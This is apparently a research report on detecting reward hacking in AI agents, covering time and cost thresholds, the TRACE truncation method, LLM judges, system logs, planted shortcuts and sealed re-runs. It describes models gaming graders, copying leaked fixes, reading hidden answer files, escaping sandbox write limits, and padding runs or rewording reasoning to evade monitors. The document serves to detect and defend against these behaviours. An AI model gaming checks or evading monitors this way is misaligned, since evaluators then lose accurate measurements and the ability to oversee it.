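Whether a fast solution is legitimate sometimes depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose a task asks an agent to repair a bug in an old version of a software library, and the model's training data included the current version, which contains the fix. A company that wants help maintaining the library would count knowing the fix as useful expertise, but in a benchmark of debugging ability it is a leaked answer. The model may take the same time and write the same patch in both cases, so the evaluator cannot use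 either to tell them apart.

### Skewed times and small samples

Thresholds can also fail for statistical reasons. Run times are skewed, like the response times that *Upon Repeated Reflection* converted to logarithms before comparing them. Without this conversion, a check for fast runs can miss most shortcuts. If the median honest time is 600 seconds and the log standard deviation is 0.5, the mean time is 680 seconds and the ordinary standard deviation is 362. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation puts the 5% cut-off at 84 seconds and the 1% cut-off below zero. Only about one honest run in 25,000 is faster than 84 seconds, and the check would miss a shortcut that typically takes 180 seconds 94% of the time. On the log scale, the 5% cut-off is 264 seconds and catches 78% of such shortcuts.

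Taking logarithms does not guarantee a normal distribution, and departures from normality matter most at strict thresholds. Suppose log times follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has more extreme values than a normal curve with the same standard deviation. A threshold that would flag 5% of honest runs if log times were normal then flags about 4%, while one that would flag 0.1% flags 0.5%, five times too many. An evaluator who sets a very strict threshold to avoid false accusations is therefore relying on the part of the distribution with the least data.

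One rule that assumes no particular distribution flags a new run only if it used less of the measured resource, such as time or tokens, than all n earlier honest runs of the same task by the same agent. Ignoring ties, an honest new run has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the lowest. The false positive rate is therefore 5% with 19 earlier runs and 1% with 99, but reaching 0.1% requires 999 honest runs of a single task.

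Testing the check on known honest runs has similar limits. If the check flags none of 60 honest runs, the true false positive rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest runs without a flag.

A small baseline also concentrates the errors on certain tasks. Suppose the evaluator averages five honest runs and flags anything more than 1.64 standard deviations below that average. If the five runs on a task happened to be slow, and their average is one standard error too high, the check flags 12% of honest runs. If the five runs were fast by the same amount, it flags 2%. Several flags on one task may therefore all come from the same bad estimate.

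### Testing many runs at once

With 1,000 runs, even a very low FPR can produce false flags. One solution is to limit the familywise error rate, the chance of making any false flag. Keeping it at 5% requires a threshold of about 0.005% for each run. Another solution is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the runs from least to most probable under honest work. For a limit of 10%, it finds the last run whose probability is no more than its rank times 0.1/1,000, and flags that run and all those before it.

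If 50 of the 1,000 runs are hacks that save 70%, and the log standard deviation is 0.5, the rules have roughly these results:

| Rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% FPR for each run | 39 | 47 |
| 10% of flags wrong on average | 15 | 2 |
| 5% chance of any wrong flag | 3 | almost always 0 |

Chen and colleagues prefer rates like the second for monitoring exam items, because the same limit makes sense for a pool of any size. The familywise threshold becomes stricter with every item added. If reviewers read every flagged run, catching five times as many hacks seems worth two wrong flags in 17.

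If runs are independent and the FPR is 5%, an honest agent with 50 passes has a 92% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag is very weak evidence against the agent. The chance of seven or more flags is only about 1%. But an honest agent could easily get seven flags by using one familiar technique on a whole family of tasks.

An evaluator can also run one test per agent instead of one per run. Johnson, Talley and colleagues (2019), in *When is fast too fast?*, propose comparing candidates' total response time with their total exam score. This reduces the number of tests and the effect of odd results on single questions. For AI agents, however, an honest new model would also produce a high score in a short total time.

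### Whether a flag justifies a penalty

The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, treats suspicious exam statistics as a reason to investigate. Its *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012) recommends using several methods of analysis, with statistical controls to limit false detections, and identifying only cases where strong evidence warrants further investigation. It also says that accused students and staff should be told what the allegation is based on, including whether it came from a statistical test, and have a way to appeal.

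How much evidence should trigger an investigation is less settled. Gregory Cizek, NCME's president at the time of that guidance, used to think that having more than one source of evidence was nearly always important. In a statement quoted in Caveon's *Unlocking the Mystery of the Validity Triangle*, he leans towards accepting "a single strong piece of evidence" as enough to investigate further, which is still a lower bar than the one for a penalty.

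Caveon, a test-security company, argues that statistics can never prove cheating, because cheating involves both behaviour and intent, but can show that a score is too doubtful to trust. ETS, which runs the GRE, makes a similar distinction when it cancels scores as invalid. ETS's *Scoring Policies* require "substantial evidence", which they define as enough to persuade a reasonable person and describe as a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. This evidence can include unusual answer patterns, differences in handwriting, or inconsistent performance on different parts of a test. In the United States, ETS notifies test takers in writing and considers their reply before cancelling a score on these grounds.

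A New York law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, requires the substantial evidence to come from an investigation. The test taker can then choose cancellation with a refund, a free private retest, or arbitration or judicial review.

Statistics have nonetheless carried great weight in some disputes. Education Week's *Judge Upholds E.T.S. Policy in Case on Suspected Cheating* (1983) describes a trial over the SAT scores of four students. Of 85 verbal questions, all four students answered 42 correctly, and at least three gave the same wrong answer on 17. ETS experts put the odds of such agreement by chance at less than one in 300 billion. The students' lawyer called the index behind the analysis "a piece of statistical garbage", but the judge upheld ETS's policy.

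A probability that small makes chance a very poor explanation, but it does not rule out other explanations. Students with matching answers may have learned the same mistakes from the same lessons. An agent's fast run time may be due to a new technique, a faster server or a bad baseline. The accused therefore need a chance to respond. Education Week (1993) reported a study by Haney, who charged that ETS had failed to explain its procedures adequately to students under suspicion and to consider their evidence. The study drew on one student's case and the court transcript of another, so it is weak evidence for the further claim that hundreds or thousands of cases violated professional standards.

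Evaluators face a similar choice when deciding whether to remove flagged runs from a score automatically. Suppose two models each pass 1,000 of 2,000 attempts. The first is honest and twice as fast as the baseline. The second works at the baseline speed, and 50 of its passes are hacks. If we apply the 40% flag rate to the first model and the original check to the second, automatic removal would lower the honest model's score from 50% to 30% and the other's only to 47%.

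An evaluator can tolerate many false positives if the only consequence is that someone spends time reading a log. Before publishing a lower score or making a public accusation of cheating, the evaluator needs evidence about what happened in the run. Under NIST's definition of cheating, though, the evaluator can exclude a pass without proving intent.

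## Padding, evasion and measuring effort by truncation

A candidate who knows that the exam board checks response times could try to slow down. Van der Linden (2009), in *A bivariate lognormal response-time model for the detection of collusion*, considers this for pairs of test takers who work together. The model identifies pairs whose times rise and fall together even after allowing for each question's time intensity and each person's speed. Van der Linden grants that colluders might fake realistic times but expects them to find it too difficult. Expected times on a typical test differ by a factor of five to eight between questions, so colluders would have to guess how long each unseen question should take while also solving it, watching the clock and making sure they finish. They could instead divide the questions in advance, but each person's times would then be so uneven that a check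 on individuals should flag them.

Smith and Davis-Becker (2011), in *Detecting Suspect Examinees*, take the opposite view and advise against using high scores in very short times to identify individual cheats, because a cheat could easily slow down. They describe a 40-question certification exam with a median time of 43 seconds per question, or about 29 minutes in total. A cluster of candidates scored at or near 100% in under nine minutes, which they treat as a sign that the exam has leaked.

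The two views are compatible because they concern different checks. Anyone can raise their total time by waiting, but producing a believable time for each question is harder, and slowing down evenly isn't enough. If the hypothetical candidate with a z of 2.4 took twice as long over every question, the speed difference between leaked and secure items would stay the same, and so would the z. But faking is easier with preknowledge than with collusion, because the candidate has already seen the leaked questions and has time to spare.

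Smith and Davis-Becker's remedy is to compare scores instead of times. They had 642 candidates answer 25 fresh questions that had presumably not leaked. They flagged 124 candidates whose estimated ability was far lower on these than on the regular exam, enough to lower a 95% chance of a correct answer to 50%. One candidate got all 40 regular questions right and none of eight fresh ones. With only the eight easiest fresh questions and a looser threshold, they could find about 73 of the 124 while flagging around seven others.

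Working slowly doesn't help an agent solve a task it doesn't understand, so this comparison is hard to evade. But it would catch fewer agents. Many of those that took shortcuts in Thaman's benchmark could apparently have done the work without them, so their scores on secure tasks would look normal.

### Padding in agent runs

Van der Linden's reasons for expecting faking to fail don't apply well to agents. An agent can read the whole task before it starts, usually has a generous time limit, and doesn't have to save time for other questions. It also has little reason to avoid extra work, because someone else pays for the tokens.

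An agent that pads its run to evade a check for unusually low resource use would need only a rough idea of how much honest work uses, because the check has only a lower limit. If log resource use has a standard deviation of 0.34, a 5% threshold lies at 57% of typical honest use. A hacked run that would otherwise use 30% as much as honest work therefore escapes the check if extra activity brings it to 57%. Some hacked runs will reach that level without any attempt to deceive, for example because the agent copies an answer and then tests and documents it as usual.

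There appears to be no published case of an agent padding a run to get past a time or cost check, but this may only be because few evaluators use such checks.

Using several measures makes a check harder to fool, because extra activity rarely raises all of them in the same proportions as honest work. An agent that invents its training results may write a long report about them, but its logged computing time will still be very short. Evaluators can also look for signs that don't depend on length. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests a detector for reward hacking during code generation by comparing hacked and honest runs on the same problem that ended at the same turn. The detector's AUC was 0.998, as high as when runs were not matched by turn, so it did not need a difference in length.

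### Selection without intent

Padding can become more common even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. If a developer checks time or resource use during reinforcement learning and gives no reward to flagged runs, training reinforces the hacked runs whose usage happens to be normal.

A simplified example shows how quickly this could happen. At first, 20% of a model's attempts are fast hacks, 5% are slow hacks and 75% are honest. Hacks always pass the grader, and honest attempts pass 40% of the time. The check flags 80% of the fast hacks but only 5% of the other passing runs. In each round of training, every kind of attempt grows or shrinks in proportion to its average reward:

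| Rounds of training | Fast hacks | Slow hacks | Honest attempts | Share of hacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| 1 | 11% | 13% | 77% | 39% |
| 2 | 5% | 28% | 67% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 50% | 48% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 87% | 13% | 5% |

After five rounds, the check flags hacks no more often than honest passes. The total number of flags has also dropped, so the developer might think the problem has gone away. The check does slow the spread of hacking. After three rounds with the check, hacks make up 52% of attempts, compared with 84% without it.

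*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar drift when a small model was trained against monitors that read its output or internal activity. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up.

The distinction between evasion and selection matters for how an evaluator responds. An agent that deliberately evades a check has to know or suspect the check exists, and it may mention this in its reasoning. Selection doesn't leave that kind of evidence, but it is easier to prevent, because a developer can keep the check out of training and use it only for measurement. Even then, some selection remains if the developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags.

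### How TRACE measures reasoning effort

A model can make its reasoning longer without needing any more of it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduces a detector called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which measures how much of the written reasoning a model needs before it can get the reward. (A 2026 benchmark for testing reward-hacking detectors on code has the same name but is unrelated.) TRACE works as follows:

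1. Let the model write its full chain of thought and answer.
2. Cut the chain of thought off at a series of points, each a percentage of its length.
3. At each point, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
4. Estimate the expected reward at that point. For mathematics, this is the share of five sampled answers that the grader accepts. For code, it is the share of tests that one program passes, or 1 if the program exploits a loophole in the grader.
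5. Plot the expected reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

This area is the TRACE score of a single response. It is different from the AUC of a detector, which compares many hacked and honest cases. Here are two invented responses, with straight lines drawn between the points:

| Reasoning kept | Expected reward, honest | Expected reward, hacked |
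|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| TRACE score | 0.28 | 0.98 |

Padding makes a response look more normal on a length check but raises its TRACE score. If a model can get the reward after 100 tokens of reasoning, the reward is available for 80% of the text when it writes 500 tokens and 90% when it writes 1,000.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube. The correct answer, 24, also appears before the question, disguised as a problem number. The model works through the geometry, gets a wrong result, appears to correct itself and ends with 24. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model could already give the hinted answer, though someone reading the full reasoning would probably see only an ordinary mistake and correction.

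An evaluator also has to decide how high a score is suspicious. TRACE uses the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold, and classifies any response that scores higher as a hack. Before that training, the model mostly solves the easier problems, so its average should reflect normal effort on those. Harder problems should need more of the reasoning, so a trained model that needs less of it on them has probably found a shortcut. Like a baseline taken from an agent's past speed, this threshold depends on the earlier behaviour having been honest.

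### Planted loopholes and results

The researchers created four loopholes and trained models to exploit them. They used a Llama model and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt includes a correct solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

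The researchers used counterfactual tests to identify which responses were hacks. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. For a loophole in the grader, they graded the same response again with the loophole removed. They also trained models without any loopholes and gave them the same hinted questions, to rule out the hint alone as the cause of a high TRACE score.

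As a model began to hack, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of an equivalent model trained without loopholes stayed flat. The length of the chain of thought changed similarly for both models, so a check on reasoning length would not have separated them. For example, with the grader that accepts negative numbers, some models wrote out the normal reasoning and only put a minus sign in front of the final answer. TRACE detected them because they already gave negative answers when cut off early.

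The paper reports detection results as F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the true positive rate. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of hacks, and a perfect check scores 1. In the report's first example, a check flagged 125 runs and caught 80 of 100 hacks, so its F1 is 160/225, or 0.71. F1 also depends on how common hacks are, so with only 20 hacks among the 1,000 runs and the same error rates, it would fall to 0.38.

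In one setting, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on data where every prompt had a loophole, then tested it on questions with and without the loophole. In mathematics, TRACE had an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter language model that monitored the reasoning. In code, TRACE had an F1 of about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. Monitoring worked better in mathematics because the monitor could often find logical errors, whereas in code the model's explanations of the copied solutions looked reasonable.

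The mathematics result is impressive, but the F1 of 0.6 on code is hard to interpret. If half of the responses were hacks, flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67. TRACE clearly beat the monitor on code, but it may not have been accurate enough to be useful.

In a more realistic setting, only some of the training data had a loophole. The researchers either put hints into about a quarter of the mathematics problems, all from one source, or gave half of the problems a flawed grader. In both cases, TRACE's F1 quickly rose above 0.8 once the model began to hack.

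The paper also uses TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model how the groups differed. It correctly identified the disguised problem numbers, which it failed to do when the responses were grouped by the monitor's verdicts. But the researchers had told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so it didn't have to discover the loophole unaided.

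TRACE and a 72-billion-parameter monitor seem to have different strengths. The researchers made some hints harder to use by replacing a number such as 12 with 3×3+3. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints, but all eventually did. The monitor caught many of these hacks because the models had to work out the hint in writing. It did worse with direct hints, which take the least effort to use and should therefore be easiest for TRACE to detect.

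### What TRACE needs in order to work

To use TRACE, an evaluator must be able to read the model's reasoning, cut it off and make the model continue from that point. This is straightforward with an open model, but an outside evaluator cannot do it with a commercial model whose provider hides the reasoning.

Truncation also requires the model to write some reasoning. The smallest Qwen model learned to exploit the keyword loophole in code without writing any, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. An ordinary length check would work better here, since a response with no reasoning is easy to spot.

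TRACE assumes that an honest model needs most of its reasoning to find the answer, which is not true of questions it can answer at once or guess from a few options. The researchers found that models relied less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles. Some models also keep thinking after they have solved a problem. If an honest model finds the answer a fifth of the way through and spends the rest checking it, its score will be about 0.8. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on clean questions and adjusting the threshold.

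The threshold can be too high if the starting model already exploits hints in its prompts, because this raises the model's average score. TRACE would then miss some hacks. A set of questions known to be clean would give a safer baseline.

Using TRACE as a penalty in training could cause the selection problem described above. The researchers expect that a model trained this way would learn hacks that get the reward only after the full chain of thought, but they did not test this.

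### Retests and variants from 2026

In later studies, TRACE has still performed worse on code than on mathematics. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a new method, ConfLens, on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. ConfLens also cuts off the reasoning and forces an answer, but it measures only how strongly the model favours particular words at the start of that answer. If the model already has an answer, most of the probability goes to very few words. ConfLens was about 15 times faster than TRACE because it doesn't need a grader or repeated samples.

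These are the AUCs of the two detectors, averaged over the three models:

| Task and shortcut | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open hint | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, disguised hint | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics, flawed grader | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Code, open hint | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Code, solution placed in the prompt without comment | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Code, flawed grader | 0.72 | 0.74 |

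An AUC of 0.64 is not far above chance. Zhang and colleagues think shortcuts are harder to detect in code because the answers are much longer, which makes it difficult to estimate from a forced answer what the model has already decided. If they are right, detection should be harder still for software agents. Asking the models how confident they were was no substitute for truncation, since they often reported less confidence in answers they had reached through a shortcut.

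Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, also remove the need for a grader, by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. They record the first point at which at least four out of five match. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without the answer as a hint. The model typically reached this point 73% of the way through its reasoning without the hint and 3% of the way through with it. The AUC was 0.88 overall and 0.93 on the 40 problems the model solved both times.

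The experiment shows that the method easily detects an answer in the prompt, but not necessarily that the model used it. Shen and colleagues did not train the model to cheat, and they left the hint in the prompt when they forced an early answer, so a model that had ignored the hint and solved the problem properly might still have repeated it at that point. On some easy problems, the model also settled on an answer early without a hint. The method is also slow, because checking a single response can require dozens of short additional answers.

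The least favourable results for TRACE come from *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which shares a co-author with the original paper. Its method, GRIFT, calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. It then sorts responses into two groups by the direction of this change, and a reviewer labels 16 examples from each group. GRIFT had an F1 of around 0.8 on code and logic questions, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. Early in mathematics training, when hacking was still spreading, TRACE reached at most 0.53. GRIFT has the advantage of labelled examples, which TRACE doesn't use. Hacked and honest responses again showed no clear difference in length.

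Wang and colleagues also used both detectors to select training data, which gives a small real test of selection by effort. They took a model that had partly learned to hack, collected responses that earned the reward, and trained it further on those that a detector judged honest. The table shows how many test problems the model could then solve without relying on a leaked answer:

| Further training | Mathematics | Code |
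|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random rewarded responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Responses selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Responses selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

For comparison, a model trained without any loopholes solved 48.4% of the mathematics problems and 36.5% of the code problems.

TRACE helped in mathematics, where 71% of the responses it selected passed the counterfactual tests, compared with 88% for GRIFT. In code, the model was slightly worse after selection with TRACE than after random selection. Its accuracy on prompts with a leaked solution rose to 67%, compared with 55% after random selection, so it apparently relied more on the leaks. This is only one model and one round of selection, but we would expect this result if TRACE had let through the hacks that looked like normal effort.

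### Truncating an agent run

All these experiments use small models that answer a question in a single response, without tools. No published study appears to have applied TRACE to an agent with tools, where an evaluator would have to cut off actions as well as reasoning. The evaluator could save a copy of the sandbox at regular intervals, restart the agent from each copy with an instruction to submit immediately, and grade each submission. An agent that had already read the official patch could submit it and pass, while an honest agent's half-finished bug fix would usually fail.

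The area under the curve would be less informative here than in the experiments with hints, because an agent often has to find its shortcut first. In the research tasks studied by Huang and colleagues, the median hack began 71% of the way through the run. If the reward becomes available only at that point, the area is about 0.29, nearly the same as for the honest response in the invented example. An instruction to submit early could also make an honest agent take a shortcut it otherwise wouldn't.

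But forced submissions could help an evaluator find where to look in a long log. If an agent can pass from a certain step onwards, the evaluator can find that step by testing the midpoint of the run, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a run of 2,347 steps, the median in SWE-Marathon, this would take about twelve forced submissions. The evaluator could then read what the agent did just before that step, which might be finishing a genuine fix or opening a file that contained the answer.

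## Checking a flagged run: transcripts, system logs and sealed re-runs

To tell a genuine fix from a copied one, an evaluator needs evidence of what the agent did. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, became suspicious when Anthropic's Fable 5 scored unusually well on Cursor's private benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional customer story, Cursor's team read the logs and found that the model was solving problems no other model had solved, and with fewer operations. Time or resource checks will often flag runs like this, which look too good and which evaluators can clear only by reading the logs.

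### Language models as judges

Few evaluators can read thousands of logs themselves, so many use a language model as a judge. For *Terminal Wrench*, the collection of exploit runs and honest runs on the same tasks, GPT-5.4 gave each log a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The researchers also tested it on two edited versions of the exploit logs:

| What the judge saw | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
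| The complete log | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning reworded to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Only the actions and their output | 0.92 | 44% |

The 82% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the complete logs still contained the instruction to hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that a classifier using only which words appear in the first two entries of these logs had an AUC of about 0.97. The reworded logs are a fairer test, although 34% of them still mentioned the adversarial role assigned to the agent.

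Judges do better when they have less to read. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming-contest problems and showed the judge only the problem and the finished program. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. But the whole data set had only 12 hacks, and people reviewed few of the programs that no detector had flagged. On METR's more complex tasks, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks.

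*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with human reviewers on several benchmarks. The judges found some real flaws that random reading would probably have missed, but their accuracy varied substantially with the benchmark, the type of flaw and the judge model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates on one benchmark will apply to another.

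Before the judges read each log, the audit by Luo and colleagues uses an ordinary program to search it for commands that touch version history, outside websites or the grader's files. If an agent has read the version history, the program also compares what the command printed with what the agent submitted. This helps distinguish an agent that copied a fix from one that only looked at old commits. On the 31 runs where two human reviewers agreed on a detailed label, the judges reached the same verdict every time.

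### Small trained detectors

Belenky and colleagues used *Terminal Wrench* to train a detector with only 14 million parameters. They first removed the reworded logs that still mentioned the adversarial role, and training then took 15 hours on a laptop. An encoder turns each log into a list of 128 numbers, and training makes the lists for hacked runs differ from those for honest runs. A simple classifier then uses the numbers to estimate the probability of a hack. The researchers tested the detector on tasks that were not in the training data.

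With the agent's reasoning visible, the encoder caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 on the same cleaned data. The encoder's test was harder because its non-hacked runs included some where the agent was told to hack but solved the task honestly or failed. On the same runs that GPT-5.4 judged, the encoder caught 91%. The researchers roughly estimate that GPT-5.4 costs one cent per log and the encoder a ten-thousandth of that.

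Rewording can hide a hack from the encoder, though. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 hacked runs that the encoder had caught, the encoder missed seven of them, even though the commands were the same. The encoder's data also came from only three agents, all of which were instructed to hack, so it may do worse on agents that hack without being told to.

A second encoder, trained on the task description, tool calls and terminal output without the agent's reasoning, caught only 23% of hacks and had an AUC of 0.76. It was best at recognising runs where the agent inspected the grader, for example by searching for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. The hacks it missed mostly contained ordinary commands for listing and reading files.

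A check on time or resource use ignores even the choice of commands, so it might catch fewer than 23% of hacks. However, it compares a run with honest runs of the same task by the same agent, which the encoder can't do. The encoder scores each log by itself and reads at most 4,096 tokens, so it may not detect how long a run was. GPT-5.4's 44% also shows that the actions contain more evidence than the small encoder found. Still, many hacked runs look ordinary without the reasoning, and a check that ignores content depends entirely on its baseline of honest runs.

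A second detector is worth adding only if it catches hacks the first one misses. On a sample of 500 runs, the full encoder caught 143 of 167 hacks. Adding the actions-only encoder raised this to 150 but added 43 false alarms. Resource use doesn't depend on how an agent describes its work, so a check based on it might complement a judge better, but no published study appears to have measured this.

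### Records from outside the log

An agent's log doesn't always show what its actions achieved. *BenchShield* therefore collects evidence from the system that runs the evaluation, such as which files the agent could reach, what the grader received and where the reported score came from.

In one case, an agent had to plan city districts for the strategy game Civilization VI but had no permission to write to the folder for graded answers. It found that the service managing its sandbox accepted commands without a password, and used that service to put its answer in the folder. None of the task's files mention the service, so a reviewer who checked only the task would not have noticed this weakness. The grader rejected the answer, so a check limited to passing runs would also have missed the attempt.

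*BenchShield* tested its complete system, which combines these records with several language-model auditors, on 144 runs:

| Runs | Flagged as hacks | Not flagged | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hacked | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| 84 honest | 3 | 71 | 10 |

The reported accuracy of 96% excludes the undecided runs. Counting them as errors lowers it to 84%, which is still good. However, 34 of the honest runs only executed the task's reference solution, so they were probably easy to recognise.

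In a separate test, a language model judged whether runs were hacked using only the task, the agent's log and the outcome. On a sample of 40 hacked and honest runs (the reported percentages suggest 40 of each), it was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

*BenchShield* concludes that logs alone contain too little evidence. But a judge with no useful evidence should be right about half the time on a balanced sample, so 36% suggests that the model and the human annotators disagreed about what counts as a hack. There are several possible reasons why GPT-5.4 did so much better on *Terminal Wrench*:

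- *BenchShield* counts failed attempts as violations, whereas *Terminal Wrench* includes only exploits that earned the reward. A judge that sees a failed outcome might reasonably decide that no reward hacking took place.
- The honest runs in *Terminal Wrench* came from agents with an ordinary prompt. When Belenky and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 runs by agents that had been told to hack but had not succeeded in hacking, its median suspicion score was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for ordinary honest runs. Borderline behaviour in *BenchShield*'s honest runs could have misled its judge in the same way.
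- *Terminal Wrench* reports the share of hacks caught at a threshold chosen to give a 5% false positive rate. *BenchShield* asked for a yes-or-no answer, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

The two *BenchShield* tests also used different samples, so the difference between 36% and 96% doesn't measure the value of system records alone. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run. The part that uses only system records needs no language model and takes less than two minutes.

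### Planting shortcuts that report their own use

An evaluator can make some hacks much easier to verify by planting the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text games such as Wordle. Agents had a simulated file system with the answer in a hidden file, and a program recorded whenever an agent opened it. When agents played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. So if an agent keeps its memory between tasks, one confirmed hack is a good reason to check all its later runs.

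Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 terminal tasks. They added a folder called "admin" containing each task's reference solution and tests, along with software that logs every attempt to read or change them. The table shows how often three of the five models accessed these files:

| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking |
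|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% |

Every recorded access was real, but agents could also have used shortcuts that nobody planted, so these rates are lower bounds on reward hacking as the benchmark defines it. Opening a file does not by itself show that an agent used it to deceive the evaluator. For example, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained a full solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without it.

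With the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. In the research tasks Huang and colleagues studied, the hacks usually began much later. Planted answers may be unusually easy to find, so a time or resource check could work better on them than on natural shortcuts.

The published logs would still be valuable for testing such a check. Unlike the agents in *Terminal Wrench*, these agents weren't told to hack, and the labels don't depend on a language model's judgement. The logs cover 2,225 runs, with each combination of model and task run once under each of five prompts.

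Evaluators can also monitor files in ordinary benchmarks. In the log-search task, a record that o3 had opened the index file would have confirmed the suspicion raised by its two tool calls. But some shortcuts don't involve a forbidden file, so *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives two language-model judges the submitted program and recomputed scores as well as the file-access records. The judges classified 57% of runs as reward hacking.

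### Repeating the task without the shortcut

If the evaluator suspects a particular shortcut, a sealed re-run can test whether the agent still succeeds without it. The largest published comparison is in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from Cursor. Jain used a language model to audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Agents mostly found fixes on the public web, and less often in the project's version history.

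Jain then closed both routes. Before each run, the evaluation software replaced the project's history with a single commit, restoring the original only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. These were the scores before and after:

| Model | Ordinary environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
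| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which suggests that the restrictions did not make honest work much harder.

Sealing lowered Opus 4.8's score of 87.1 by only 14 points. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, those successes accounted for about 55 points, so the agent could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. As in Thaman's hardening experiment, many agents that took a shortcut did not need it.

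A successful re-run doesn't show that the original run was honest. Suppose a quarter of flagged runs are hacks, and that when passes are repeated in a sealed environment, 26% of hacked ones fail and 10% of honest ones fail because of ordinary variation. One failed re-run then raises the probability of a hack from 25% to about 46%, while one successful re-run lowers it from 25% to only about 22%.

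The time and resources used in the re-runs are more informative than whether they pass:

| Result of several sealed re-runs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They pass and use about as little as the flagged run | The agent is honestly fast, or it found another shortcut |
| They pass but use much more | The agent can do the task but may have used the shortcut in the flagged run |
| They mostly fail | The agent may have needed the shortcut, or sealing may have broken the task |

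With five sealed passes and a standard deviation of 0.34 for log resource use, a flagged run falls below the 5% cut-off only if it uses less than about 45% of the sealed passes' typical amount. This comparison corrects an outdated baseline, but an honest run that used few resources by chance would still look unusually low. A fairer test repeats the task five times with the shortcut available and five times without it. If the agent regularly takes a shortcut that saves 70% of resources, the two averages of log resource use should differ by more than five standard errors. The runs in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $1.12 each, so ten re-runs of similar tasks would cost about $11.

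Other benchmarks report similar effects from sealing. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed later version history from 300 tasks and tested eight models before and after. None scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 lost eight percentage points. *GameLogicBench* (2026) found that four of five agent configurations retrieved the original source code when they had internet access, and all four scored higher with access than without.

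Some leaks are difficult to anticipate. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, found that 31% of runs in an earlier version had retrieved the original change from the internet. Another 6% had copied from earlier runs by other agents on the same computer, which blocking the internet would not have prevented.

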